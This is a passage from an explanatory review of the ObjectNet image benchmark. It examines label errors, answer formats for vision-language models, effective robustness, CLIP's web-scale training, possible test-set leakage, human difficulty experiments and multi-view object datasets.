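Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of label errors without checking the photographs by hand. They used GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, a vision-language model, because the two tend to make different mistakes. If both give the same answer and it differs from the label, there is good reason to suspect that the label is wrong.

But two models can also agree on a wrong answer. To find out how often this happens, the researchers first looked at ImageNet pictures of the classes that ObjectNet shares, using their own corrected labels. Where the models agreed with each other, they contradicted the corrected label 5.30% of the time. On ObjectNet, the models agreed on 11,916 of the 18,574 photographs and contradicted the label in 8.96% of those, or about 1,068 photographs. If the models were jointly wrong as often as on ImageNet, that would account for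 about 632 of these, and the rest would be label errors:

(8.96% − 5.30%) × 11,916 ≈ 436.

Volkov and colleagues call this a lower bound. It leaves out the 6,658 photographs on which the models disagreed, which probably include many of the confusing ones. It also misses any wrong label that both models repeated.

The calculation assumes that the two models are jointly wrong no more often on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. This is doubtful, since researchers built ObjectNet to be harder. If the models were jointly wrong on 7% of the ObjectNet photographs instead of 5.3%, the estimate would fall to about 234, and at 9% it would fall to zero. The same formula gives an estimate of 433 label errors for ImageNet-A, another test set. But the makers of ImageNet-A chose its pictures because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, so other models would probably make more mistakes there even if every label were right.

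The two percentages also come from different scoring rules. The corrected ImageNet labels accept any prominent object in the picture, while ObjectNet accepts only one. If a photograph shows a mug next to a large kettle and both models answer "kettle", the calculation counts this as evidence that the correct label, "mug", is wrong. 436 is therefore a reasonable guess at the scale of the problem, but the true number could be lower.

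Even so, label errors on this scale can explain very little of the original drop. If all 436 labels were wrong, correcting them would raise a network's accuracy by at most 2.3 points, compared with a drop of 40 to 45 points. If the labels were wrong in all 1,068 photographs where the two models contradicted them, the rise would be at most 5.7 points. Bad labels alone could produce a 40-point drop only if about 7,400 of the 18,574 photographs were mislabelled. That is hardly possible, because CLIP ViT-L/14 gave ObjectNet's label for 66% of the photographs in the tests by Taesiri and colleagues, and it would rarely match a wrong label by accident.

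ImageNet's labels are no more accurate than ObjectNet's. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of its original validation labels are wrong, including those for the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from its list of classes. Taori and colleagues had chosen their test sets believing that people had thoroughly checked the labels. They did note Borji's doubts about ObjectNet, along with his finding that a large drop in accuracy remains.

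Correcting ImageNet's labels raised EVA-02's accuracy by only 0.05 points, but GPT-5.4's by 5.1 and that of Qwen3-VL, an open model, by 6.1. Networks trained on ImageNet seem to have learned its labeling mistakes. Repeating those mistakes counts as correct on ImageNet, which slightly inflates both their scores there and the gap with ObjectNet.

### When a model answers in words

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text and reply in words. Their replies aren't limited to a fixed set of classes, so the tester has to map each reply to a class. Kisel and colleagues studied how much this step matters, using 625 ImageNet classes whose labels they had corrected. They didn't test ObjectNet, but anyone who runs these models on it has to make the same choices.

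The study compared several answer formats. In the open format, the model names the object in its own words, and a program finds the class name closest in meaning. In the closed format, the prompt lists all 1,000 class names and the model has to pick one. Models sometimes reply with a name that isn't on the list, and strict scoring counts this as wrong. A more lenient version replaces that answer with the closest name on the list.

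| Model | Open | Closed, strict | Closed, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.7% | 71.4% | 74.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | 68.2% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 70.6% | 52.8% | 62.8% |

LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy varied by 18 points with the format alone. It beat InternVL3.5 by 2 points in the open format and lost to it by 20 in the strict closed format, so which model ranks first depends on the format. No format was best for all four models. The lenient closed format never gave lower accuracy than the strict one, but it can still match an answer to the wrong class. If a model calls the toppled chair a "wooden dining chair", the closest name on the list might be "folding chair" or "dining table".

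Kisel and colleagues also tried multiple choice, with one right answer and three wrong ones. Models score higher in this format than in the others. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points lower when the researchers chose wrong answers that networks often confuse with the right one than when they drew the wrong answers at random. For example, a padlock is easier to identify when the wrong answers are a banana, a bicycle and a sock than when one of them is a combination lock.

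Correcting the labels raised these models' scores by 6 to 11 points, but part of the gain came from how Kisel and colleagues scored the 4.3% of pictures that contain no object from ImageNet's list. They counted every answer to these pictures as correct, which gives each model up to 4.3 points regardless of how well it recognises objects. Volkov and colleagues later left such pictures out.

The format may matter less on ObjectNet because it has 313 class names to ImageNet's 1,000, and Kisel and colleagues found that stray answers become more common as the list gets longer. But ObjectNet's list includes several kinds of towel, so if a model answers "towel" in its own words, the tester has to decide which class to match it to.

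## Web-scale training and the size of the gap

In the tests by Taesiri and colleagues, ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-L/14 did about equally well on ImageNet with one ordinary crop per picture, but on ObjectNet ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 40 points and CLIP's by about 9. Class names and wrong labels account for a few points each, so they can't explain a difference that large.

ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled pictures, and CLIP on 400 million pictures with captions. Comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data, because CLIP was also trained on different pictures, with captions instead of labels, and by a different method, and it was never trained to sort pictures into ImageNet's classes.

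### Effective robustness

To compare networks fairly, researchers need a way to separate how well a network handles unusual photographs from how well it recognizes objects in general. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. The first falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and the second falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test only because it started higher, and it lost 14 points instead of 5.

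Their solution is effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted test beyond what its standard accuracy would lead one to expect. They plot many ordinary ImageNet networks, with standard accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, and fit a curve β through the points. A model *f* then has an effective robustness of

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)),

where acc₁ is its standard accuracy and acc₂ its shifted accuracy. A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero.

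The curve becomes a straight line when both accuracies are converted to logits. The logit of an accuracy *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain.

The scores that Taesiri and colleagues published are enough for a small version. Fitting a line to their five networks other than CLIP gives

logit(β(*x*)) = −2.07 + 1.24 × logit(*x*).

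CLIP's ImageNet accuracy of 75.03% has a logit of 1.10, so the line gives −2.07 + 1.24 × 1.10 = −0.71, which converts back to 33%. CLIP actually scored 66%, so its effective robustness is about 33 points. ResNet-50's is 2 points, and that of ViT-B/32, the weakest of the five by this measure, is −3. (Five networks make a rough curve, and it is rougher still outside the range they cover, from 56% to 76% on ImageNet.)

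The raw gap between the two scores is simpler to calculate, but it can rank models differently from their distance to the curve because the expected gap changes along the curve. A typical network that scores 75% on ImageNet has a gap of 42 points, while one that scores 90% has a gap of 24. If network A scores 90% on ImageNet and 64% on ObjectNet, and network B scores 75% and 40%, A has the smaller gap, at 26 points against 35. But A is 2 points below the curve and B is 7 points above it, so B does better on ObjectNet than its ImageNet score would suggest.

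### 204 networks and one curve

Taori and colleagues fitted their ObjectNet curve to 78 networks trained on ImageNet in the usual way, from AlexNet to the best of 2019. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 95% of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy on the logit scale (r² = 0.95). Over those seven years, new designs raised accuracy on both datasets, but ObjectNet accuracy stayed close to what the curve predicted from ImageNet accuracy.

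The other networks in the collection of 204 each had some feature that might have lifted them above the ObjectNet curve. Many had trained on pictures with added noise, blur or other distortions, or on pictures deliberately altered to fool them. These methods worked against the distortions but gave little or no effective robustness on ObjectNet. Among the networks with special training, how well a network handled distorted pictures was almost uncorrelated with how far above the ObjectNet curve it was.

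Training on much more data was the only approach that helped with any consistency, but the gains were small and some networks gained nothing. The collection included networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures, more than twice as many as CLIP would use. In July 2020, Taori and colleagues concluded that even a thousand times more data was far from closing the gap and that progress would probably need new algorithms.

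### What CLIP changed

OpenAI released CLIP six months later. It consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained together to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its own caption, and different lists for mismatched pictures and captions. To classify a photograph, the tester writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a chair", and CLIP picks the text that best matches the photograph. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on the list of classes.

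*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on seven shifted test sets, including ObjectNet, by up to 75%. The scores from Taesiri and colleagues suggest a similar reduction for ObjectNet alone, from 40 points to 9, or 78%.

OpenAI then adapted CLIP to ImageNet by fitting a simple classifier on top of its unchanged picture network, using ImageNet's training pictures and labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which OpenAI equates with about three years of progress in the field, but accuracy on ObjectNet fell by 3.8 points. On the five-network curve, the same ImageNet gain corresponds to a gain of about 18 points on ObjectNet (though 85% is well outside the range of the fit), so CLIP had lost most of its effective robustness. CLIP kept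 more of its advantage when the researchers used only a few ImageNet pictures per class, and lost more as they added pictures.

This may explain why the earlier networks with huge training sets had performed worse than expected. Nearly all of them were trained on ImageNet last, which was how researchers usually prepared a network for testing.

The experiment also shows how much effective robustness depends on what one counts as standard accuracy. CLIP's image encoder produced the same output for every photograph before and after the new classifier was trained, so it had lost none of its ability to register a chair from an odd angle. The new classifier had learned to match those outputs to ImageNet's labels. Some of what it learned may have been capture bias, such as an association between chairs and upright backrests. Some was probably ImageNet's labelling habits, which are unrelated to pose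 and don't help with ObjectNet.

ImageNet understates the accuracy of a model that hasn't learned those habits, which makes the model's effective robustness look larger. Volkov and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet's labels raised the accuracy of SigLIP, a vision-language model similar to CLIP, by 3.0 points, while networks trained on ImageNet's labels gained about 1 point or less. If CLIP also gained 3 points, the five-network curve would predict an ObjectNet score of 38% for it instead of 33%. ImageNet's labels may therefore account for up to 5 of CLIP's 33 points of effective robustness, but they don't affect its 30-point lead over ResNet-50 on ObjectNet.

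### Captions or pictures?

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to find out which of CLIP's differences mattered. Testing the effect of captions requires two models trained on the same pictures, one with captions and one with labels. ImageNet has no captions, but many of its pictures came from Flickr, so the researchers retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. The text contained the name of the picture's class in 94% of cases.

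They trained one series of models on the captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the labels. Both series used the same image network design. Within each series, they varied the number of training images. The table pairs models with similar ImageNet accuracy.

| What the model learned from | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, 20% of the pictures | 22.8% | 4.4% |
| Captions, 60% of the pictures | 23.0% | 6.6% |
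| Labels, 30% of the pictures | 29.3% | 6.0% |
| Captions, all the pictures | 31.5% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 60% of the pictures | 41.2% | 11.2% |
| Captions, all the pictures, with OpenAI's trained text network | 38.3% | 11.6% |
| Labels, all the pictures | 48.7% | 15.8% |
| Labels rewritten as sentences ("a photo of a…"), all the pictures | 50.5% | 13.9% |

Fang and colleagues concluded that both series follow roughly the same trend and that captions don't make a model more robust. That is a little too strong for ObjectNet, where the models trained on captions are about 2 points ahead of label-trained models with similar ImageNet accuracy. That is a lot when the scores are this low, and in logits it is between a fifth and a third of CLIP's lead over the curve. But training on sentences made from the labels puts a model about 3 points behind, so CLIP's method of matching pictures to text doesn't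 help by itself. The two series also differed in training length and other settings, which could easily produce differences of this size. Captions may contribute to CLIP's lead, but they are clearly not the main cause.

Using the text network that OpenAI had already trained on 400 million captions raised accuracy on both test sets, but the lead over label-trained models stayed at about 2 points. If CLIP's robustness came from its knowledge of language, this network would probably have widened the lead.

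The researchers then tried to get CLIP's robustness with hardly any language. They used almost 15 million captioned Flickr pictures from YFCC. They first trained a picture network without any text, teaching it to recognise when two altered copies came from the same picture. To teach it names, they searched the captions for ImageNet's class names and used each match as a label. This labelled only 11% of the pictures and left 47 classes with no examples, including bath towels, which are also in ObjectNet.

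Despite this, the network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the YFCC pictures and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Both were further above the curve than models trained on ImageNet. The shifted scores are averages over several test sets, so they don't show how much of the gain came from ObjectNet.

YFCC did this even though its pictures come from the same website as many of ImageNet's. The photographers had much the same habits, but the pictures were selected differently. ImageNet's pictures all came from searches for the name of a thing, while YFCC also includes pictures that would never come up in a search for "chair" but have a chair somewhere in them. ImageNet's narrow range of views may therefore come partly from how its makers found the pictures, and not only from how people take them.

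Fang and colleagues also tried more than a hundred ways of wording the class descriptions, including adding random words. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by making the model worse. Replacing some of a network's answers with random ones has the same effect. If half of ResNet-50's answers were random, it would score about 38% on ImageNet and 19% on ObjectNet. The five-network curve predicts about 6% on ObjectNet for a network with that ImageNet score, so the random answers would raise ResNet-50's effective robustness from 2 points to 12. For this reason, Taori and colleagues recommend also reporting relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test, which here would be a loss of about 18 points.

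To rule out training set size as an explanation, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments that trained networks on random subsets of a collection. Smaller subsets lowered accuracy but left the networks on the same curve. However, Taori and colleagues ran their experiment on photographs from a test set other than ObjectNet and trained on at most the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet. They warned that size might start to matter only beyond that point.

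Fang and colleagues consider the remaining factor, the choice of pictures, the main cause of CLIP's robustness. They describe CLIP's training pictures as more diverse, but OpenAI hadn't released them, so nobody outside the company could count how many showed objects in unusual positions, such as chairs lying on their backs.

### Newer models

Volkov and colleagues' search for wrong labels also gives a rough idea of how two more recent models do on ObjectNet. GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g both gave ObjectNet's label for about 10,850 of the 18,574 photographs in the overlap classes, so each is at least 58% accurate.

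Their average accuracy also has a likely upper limit of 76%, which holds if at most one of them was right whenever they disagreed. If one reached 85%, for example, the other could have reached at most 68%. The limit isn't strict, because two different ImageNet labels, such as two kinds of chair, can both be correct for one ObjectNet class.

| Model | ObjectNet, 113 overlap classes | ImageNet, all classes | How the ObjectNet figure came about |
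|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 75.8% | Trained on ImageNet, one ordinary centre crop |
| BiT-L | 58.7% | 87.5% | Trained on 300 million pictures, larger centre crop |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.3% | 75.0% | Zero-shot, one ordinary centre crop |
| SigLIP2-g | At least 58% | 86.7% | Inferred from its agreement with GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | At least 58% | 72.5% | Inferred from its agreement with SigLIP2-g |

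The rows don't form a ranking, because BiT-L was given more detailed images than CLIP and the last two rows give lower bounds rather than exact scores. The ImageNet figures in those two rows also exclude pictures that contain nothing from ImageNet's list of categories. GPT-5.4 answers in words, so many of its disagreements with SigLIP2-g may have been about what to call an object.

### Did the test pictures leak?

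A high score on ObjectNet means little if the model was trained on the photographs. CLIP's training pictures came from the web, and ObjectNet had been public for over a year when OpenAI published CLIP.

But leakage would have to be enormous to explain CLIP's result. Suppose CLIP would have scored 33% without it, as the five-network curve suggests, and classified every leaked photograph correctly. To reach 66%, it would need to have seen half of the photographs, more than 9,000, during training. Each would also have needed a caption that named the object, since a photograph of a mug with a caption about somebody's kitchen wouldn't help CLIP label the mug.

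Dates provide better evidence. Workers took the ObjectNet photographs for Barbu and colleagues in the last year of a project that ended in 2019. YFCC was published in 2016, and researchers were already using JFT-300M, BiT-L's training set, in 2017, so neither collection can contain those photographs. BiT-L's accuracy on ObjectNet was still 23 points higher than that of BiT-S, the version trained only on ImageNet, so large gains are possible without leakage.

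Models trained on web pictures gathered since 2019 may have been trained on ObjectNet photographs, because copies have been online for years. The red border was meant to make such copies detectable. A program could flag every picture in a training set that has a thin red frame, which would take little effort even for billions of pictures. But it would miss trimmed copies if somebody put them online. Taori and colleagues, for example, cut two pixels from each side of every photograph, as ObjectNet's makers had told them to, which removed the border.

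ObjectNet's wrong labels could serve as a second check. If about 436 of the 18,574 labels are wrong, as Volkov and colleagues estimate, a model that always names the right object would score just under 98%. A higher score would be suspicious. A lower score would also be suspicious if the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answers as the labels, such as the wrong name for a pillow, because it would most likely have learned those mistakes from the test itself.

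### More unusual views, or less reliance on usual ones?

If leakage didn't produce CLIP's gain, pose could help explain it in two ways. CLIP's training pictures may have included more chairs seen from below and more mugs on their sides, so ObjectNet's views were less new to it. Or CLIP may have learned to rely less on the usual view, for instance because its captions mention the same chair in many settings.

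In OpenAI's experiment, adding a classifier trained on ImageNet's usual views lowered CLIP's ObjectNet score by 3.8 points, even though the image encoder was unchanged. How a model uses the features it extracts therefore affects its accuracy, but this drop is small compared with CLIP's 30-point lead. Most of that lead must come from the image encoder, which fits the idea that it was trained on a wider range of views.

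CLIP's effective robustness on ObjectNet also fits explanations that have nothing to do with rotation. Its web training pictures would also have shown it more small objects, more clutter and more badly lit kitchens, and Taesiri and colleagues suspected that it had learned by itself to do something like zooming in. Effective robustness can't distinguish between these explanations because it combines the effects of all the differences between ObjectNet and ImageNet into one number.

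Researchers could use ObjectNet's records of how each object was turned to test whether CLIP's lead over ResNet-50 comes from handling unusual poses or from something else. They would compare its lead on objects in roughly their usual position with its lead on objects lying on their sides or upside down. If CLIP leads by 30 points in both groups, web-scale training has mostly solved problems other than pose. If it leads by 10 points on upright objects and 35 on the rest, the larger lead comes from handling unusual poses better.

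## How hard the photographs are for people

Many of ObjectNet's photographs may be unrecognisable even to people. A mug photographed from directly below in a dim kitchen can look like a pale disc to anyone, so a network's failure to identify it isn't evidence of a weakness specific to networks. If enough of the photographs were like this, we would learn little about classifiers from their drop in accuracy.

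Barbu and colleagues told their checkers to be lenient, which made hard-to-recognise photographs more likely to end up in ObjectNet. They also note that it is easy to take an unrecognisable photo indoors with a cheap phone camera. Borji concluded that many of the photographs are hard even for people to recognise. He found the photographs of a tennis racket, a shovel and a tray extremely difficult, and he printed eighteen puzzling pictures with an answer key so that readers could test themselves.

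He also picked out the four easiest and four hardest photographs for ResNet-152 in each of six classes. His own sense of which were easy and which were hard matched the model's results. But this was one person's impression of 48 pictures whose labels he already knew, and he called this part of his work "somewhat anecdotal". He also didn't look for puzzling pictures in ImageNet, and such pictures could explain the drop only if ObjectNet had many more of them than ImageNet does.

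### Five thousand pictures, shown briefly

The group that made ObjectNet tested whether its photographs are harder for people than ImageNet's. *Growing ObjectNet* (Mayo, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a short workshop report, gave the early result that, after about 140,000 judgements, ObjectNet didn't seem significantly harder. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) reported the full experiment a year later, with 200,382 judgements of 4,771 pictures.

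The researchers chose 50 kinds of household object that appear in both ImageNet and ObjectNet, and selected 50 pictures of each kind from each dataset. They cropped every picture to a square around the object, because people can't move their eyes to an off-centre object while a picture is briefly flashed.

The 2,647 participants were Mechanical Turk workers using their own screens. A worker looked at a cross for half a second. The picture then appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled version of the picture, called a mask, replaced it for half a second to disrupt further processing of what the worker had just seen. The worker then chose one of 50 object names, with no time limit. Seven people saw each picture at each of the six durations, and nobody saw the same picture twice.

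The minimum viewing time of a picture is the shortest flash at which at least half of the viewers name the object correctly. Suppose the picture shows a mug lying on its side. One of seven people names it after 17 milliseconds, three after 50, five after 100, six after 150, and all seven after 250 milliseconds and after 10 seconds. Its minimum viewing time is 100 milliseconds. Mayo and colleagues also score difficulty by counting wrong answers, and the mug's score is 13 out of 42.

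Only seven people saw each picture at each flash duration, so the minimum viewing time for any single picture is a rough estimate. One more correct answer at 50 milliseconds would have halved the mug's time. Such chance differences matter much less when comparing thousands of pictures.

### Are the two datasets equally hard?

Mayo and colleagues found that the difficulty scores of the two datasets have nearly the same distribution. Both contain many pictures that almost everyone recognised at almost every duration, and few that most people got wrong. They calculated that just under 90% of the performance measured on these datasets comes from pictures that are easy for people. A model can therefore fail on most of the hard pictures and still get a high score.

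To check the online results, researchers showed 12 people in a laboratory 200 of the pictures on a fast monitor. When each picture appeared for 17 milliseconds, these people were right about half as often as the online workers, probably because the workers' slow home screens showed each picture for about twice as long as intended. With 10 seconds, the laboratory group was right nearly every time, about 10 percentage points more often than the online workers, who may have been distracted.

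Half of those 200 pictures came from ObjectNet. Even if people had recognised all 100, about 3% of ObjectNet pictures chosen in the same way could still be unrecognisable. But the result shows that too few are unrecognisable to explain a 40-point drop.

The two distributions differ slightly, however. Mayo and colleagues sorted the pictures into six groups by minimum viewing time and published the accuracy of 57 models on each group. Each percentage must be a whole number of pictures divided by the size of the group, so one can work out the group sizes. The group that needed the full 10 seconds contained 345 ObjectNet pictures and 249 ImageNet pictures. The group that people recognised after 17 milliseconds contained 117 from ObjectNet and 160 from ImageNet. About 14% of the ObjectNet pictures were therefore in the hardest group, compared with about 11% of the ImageNet pictures. That difference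 is too large to be luck, but it is small compared with the gap in the models' accuracy on the two datasets.

### The same pictures shown to models

Mayo and colleagues tested the models on the same cropped pictures. The table gives the results for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for CLIP ViT-L/14.

| Minimum viewing time | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ObjectNet | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, ObjectNet |
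|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 94.4% | 80.3% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| 50 ms | 95.5% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| 100 ms | 85.2% | 62.9% | 92.6% | 88.7% |
| 150 ms | 84.7% | 53.3% | 91.0% | 81.3% |
| 250 ms | 79.6% | 44.8% | 86.0% | 78.2% |
| 10 s | 64.7% | 27.0% | 72.3% | 70.1% |
| All pictures | 87.1% | 60.0% | 92.1% | 85.8% |

ResNet-50 and nearly every other model did worse on the pictures that people found harder. But ResNet-50 also did worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet when the pictures were equally hard for people, by 14 points for the easiest pictures and 38 for the hardest.

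If ObjectNet had contained the same mix of easy and hard pictures as ImageNet, ResNet-50 would have scored about 64% on it instead of 60%. Difficulty for people therefore accounts for about 4 points of the network's 27-point gap between the two datasets, and the other 23 come from something that is harder for the network than for people. This is strong evidence that ObjectNet is not just full of unrecognisable pictures. ResNet-152, which Barbu and colleagues had also tested, had a similar overall gap of 26 points.

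Mayo and colleagues also report that people show almost no gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet, on easy or on hard pictures. But they had sorted the pictures by how well people did on them, and two groups of pictures that people recognise after flashes of the same length will naturally have similar human scores. The large number of pictures from each dataset that turned out to be easy is better evidence.

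### Is CLIP more like a person?

CLIP ViT-L/14 was only 6 points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and only 2 points less accurate on the hardest pictures. Mayo and colleagues compared small and large models of the same family and found that in most families, the larger models improve mainly on easy pictures. CLIP was the exception because its larger models also narrowed the gap on hard pictures, which the researchers describe as a more human way of improving.

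However, the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet scores can be misleading. On the hardest pictures in each set, CLIP's own version of ResNet-50 scored 34.5% on ImageNet and 27.5% on ObjectNet, a gap of 7 points. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a gap of 38 points but scored almost the same on ObjectNet, at 27.0%. The small CLIP model looks more robust only because it did much worse on ImageNet.

Training probably contributed to this. Mayo and colleagues gave every model except CLIP extra training on ImageNet pictures of the 50 classes. OpenAI's experience adapting CLIP to ImageNet suggests that this may have widened the other models' gaps. They also write that they used both the training and the validation pictures for this training, and all of their ImageNet test pictures are validation pictures. If the models learned from any of the test pictures, their ImageNet scores are too high. The effect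 can't have been enormous, because ResNet-18 still got almost a fifth of the ImageNet pictures wrong, but it could account for some of the gap.

The finding for CLIP's largest models doesn't depend on this argument. On the hardest ObjectNet pictures, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 70.1%, while ViT-L/16, a vision transformer that had the extra training, scored 44.9%. CLIP did worse than ViT-L/16 on the hardest ImageNet pictures, so its lead on ObjectNet isn't due to being better at everything.

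### What the experiment left out

Mayo and colleagues acknowledge that the cropping removed most of the clutter. Finding a mug on a crowded counter is part of what makes ObjectNet difficult, and neither people nor models had to do it here. The experiment measured the gap between people and models only on cropped photographs, so we can't tell whether people also do better on the full ones.

The researchers used every ImageNet validation picture of the 50 classes, but chose ObjectNet pictures at random from those in which the object was "centered and clear" after cropping. This may have excluded many of the dim, blurred or half-hidden objects that Borji had noticed, so ObjectNet as a whole could be harder for people than the sample. The researchers don't report how many pictures they left out.

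After the experiment, the researchers removed another 229 pictures because the object was unrecognisable, the label or crop was wrong, or the same worker had seen the picture twice. This can't have hidden much of the difficulty people had with ObjectNet, because only 85 of the removed pictures came from it, or 3.4% of the ObjectNet pictures in the experiment. The other 144 came from ImageNet.

The list of names made the task easier too. Mayo and colleagues picked the 50 classes to be as dissimilar as possible, so the list has padlocks but no combination locks, and envelopes but no letters. It does include rulers, spatulas and matches, which Borji also found easy to confuse. Someone who glimpsed a flat white rectangle could choose "envelope" without having to rule out "letter". Models also had only 50 classes to choose from, which partly explains why ResNet-50 scored 60% on these pictures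 but only 36% on full ObjectNet photographs in the tests by Taesiri and colleagues.

People and models saw the same crops, so none of this undermines the comparison between them on these pictures. But the selection of pictures makes it risky to conclude that ObjectNet as a whole is no harder for people than ImageNet.

### Putting the room back

Researchers at the University of Plymouth have since tested people on full ObjectNet photographs. An early version of this work, *A Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (Kul and Wills, 2023), tested 25 undergraduates on ten object classes. The students and the networks had similar overall accuracy, but the networks did much worse on some everyday objects.

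In one experiment from a larger study, *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), people typed a name for the object instead of choosing from a list. Each person saw some objects cropped from their photographs and others in the full photograph. One group of 25 saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, and another 25 people looked for as long as they liked. The models chose from ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and CoCa, a vision-language model from 2022, did best.

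| | Cropped to the object | Full photograph |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 96% | 94% |
| People, 50 ms | 83% | 71% |
| CoCa | 75% | 70% |

The cluttered room around an object hardly affected people's accuracy when they had enough time to look. When they saw the photograph for only 50 milliseconds, the room lowered their accuracy by 12 points, more than it lowered CoCa's. They often mistook helmets for balls, bowls, mugs or plates, which are also round and smooth, and the researchers suspect that seeing a helmet in a kitchen made people think of crockery.

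The Plymouth figure of 94% is close to Barbu and colleagues' preliminary figure of 95%, but Barbu's annotators could list several objects, while the people in Plymouth typed one word for the object that stood out. The Plymouth researchers had also kept only photographs that all eight people in a preliminary test named correctly, which removed the puzzling ones. Their result shows that people cope well with clutter in recognisable photographs, but it doesn't measure how many ObjectNet photographs are recognisable.

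CoCa's score also suffers from the mismatch between names that affects any test using ImageNet's labels. When the researchers gave people and models the same nine names to choose from, CoCa reached 92% on the full photographs, while 398 people who saw each photograph for 50 milliseconds averaged 86%. Barbu and colleagues had wondered whether people would do no better than networks if they had little enough time, and with these nine kinds of object, people did no better than CoCa.

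A fairer test of the whole dataset would show people and models random samples of full photographs from ObjectNet and ImageNet, without removing the difficult ones, and give both groups the same list of class names. Nobody seems to have done this.

### What makes a picture hard

The larger experiment supports Borji's impression that people and networks struggle with the same pictures. Mayo and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 learned the pictures with long viewing times later in training. Its guesses about these pictures also settled at a later layer, and smaller changes to the pixels could make it wrong. From these three measurements, the researchers correctly predicted whether a picture's viewing time was short, medium or long 47.7% of the time, so the network's difficulties only partly resemble people's.

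The researchers had less success explaining what the hard pictures have in common. Many show hidden objects, bad lighting or unusual designs. For the ImageNet pictures, they could also use ImageNet-X, human annotations that record which of sixteen features, such as pose, apply to each picture. None of the sixteen was clearly related to viewing time. For example, annotators had marked pose in 21% of the pictures that people recognised after 17 milliseconds and in 23% of those that needed 10 seconds.

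Pose may still matter on ObjectNet, because ImageNet contains few chairs lying on their backs. Mayo and colleagues didn't compare viewing times across ObjectNet's assigned rotations, although the dataset records those rotations. They showed that difficulty for people doesn't explain most of ResNet-50's gap on these cropped pictures, but they didn't show how much of the gap is due to pose. Measuring that requires pictures in which little besides the pose changes, like those used in the time-limited human tests in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024).

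## Turntables, drones and hand-held video

In ObjectNet, a toppled chair and an upright one are almost always different chairs in different homes, so a network that names only the upright one may have failed on the toppled one for reasons other than its angle. Photographing one chair from many known angles keeps the object and its label the same, and often the background too, so if the network changes its answer, the change of view is the likely reason.

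### Eight collections

Researchers were building such collections long before ObjectNet. For COIL-100, in 1996, they put 100 objects on a turntable one at a time and photographed each every 5 degrees, for 72 photographs per object. Later collections added more objects per class, changes in lighting and real rooms. Most of the figures in the table come from comparisons in *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2018) and *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024).

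| Collection | Objects (classes) | Views of each object | Apparatus | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-100 (1996) | 100 (100) | 72 | Turntable, black background | Recognising one particular object from a new side |
| NORB (2004) | 50 toys (5) | 648 | Turntable, varied lighting | Recognising toys by shape, since all have the same plain paint |
| iLab-20M (2016) | 704 toy vehicles (15) | 88 | Turntable under an arch of cameras | Separating the effects of angle, lighting, focus and background |
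| CORe50 (2017) | 50 (10) | Varies | Hand-held objects on video | Recognising held objects indoors and outdoors |
| Toybox (2018) | 360 (12) | About 4,200 | Hand-held objects, camera worn as glasses | Comparing networks with how children learn |
| OOWL500 (2019) | 500 (25) | 8, with 30 shots of each | Drone | Testing ImageNet networks on a change of view |
| CO3D (2021) | About 19,000 (50) | About 80 | Video taken by paid workers | Reconstructing 3D shapes |
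| MVImgNet (2023) | About 219,000 (238) | About 30 | Video | Learning about 3D shape from real scenes |

ORBIT (2021) belongs to the same family. It consists of phone videos that blind and low-vision people made of their own belongings.

Borji, Izadi and Itti (2015) pointed out in *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object* that COIL-100 contains only one telephone and one mug. A program that recognises the mug from a new side may have learned that particular mug and not mugs in general. Their collection, iLab-20M, has at least 25 toys in each class. They placed each toy on a motorised plate over a printed satellite photograph, so that cars were on roads and boats on water. Eleven webcams on an arch photographed the toy at eight rotations, 45 degrees apart, under five lighting arrangements and with three focus settings. This produced 11 × 8 × 5 × 3 = 1,320 pictures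 of each toy on each background. Users can select pairs of pictures that differ only in the camera or only in the lighting.

A turntable never shows the underside of an object. For Toybox, Wang and colleagues wore glasses with a built-in camera and turned each object in their hands through two full turns in about 20 seconds. They kept the speed roughly constant, so the time in the video gives the approximate angle. However, a hand always covers part of the object.

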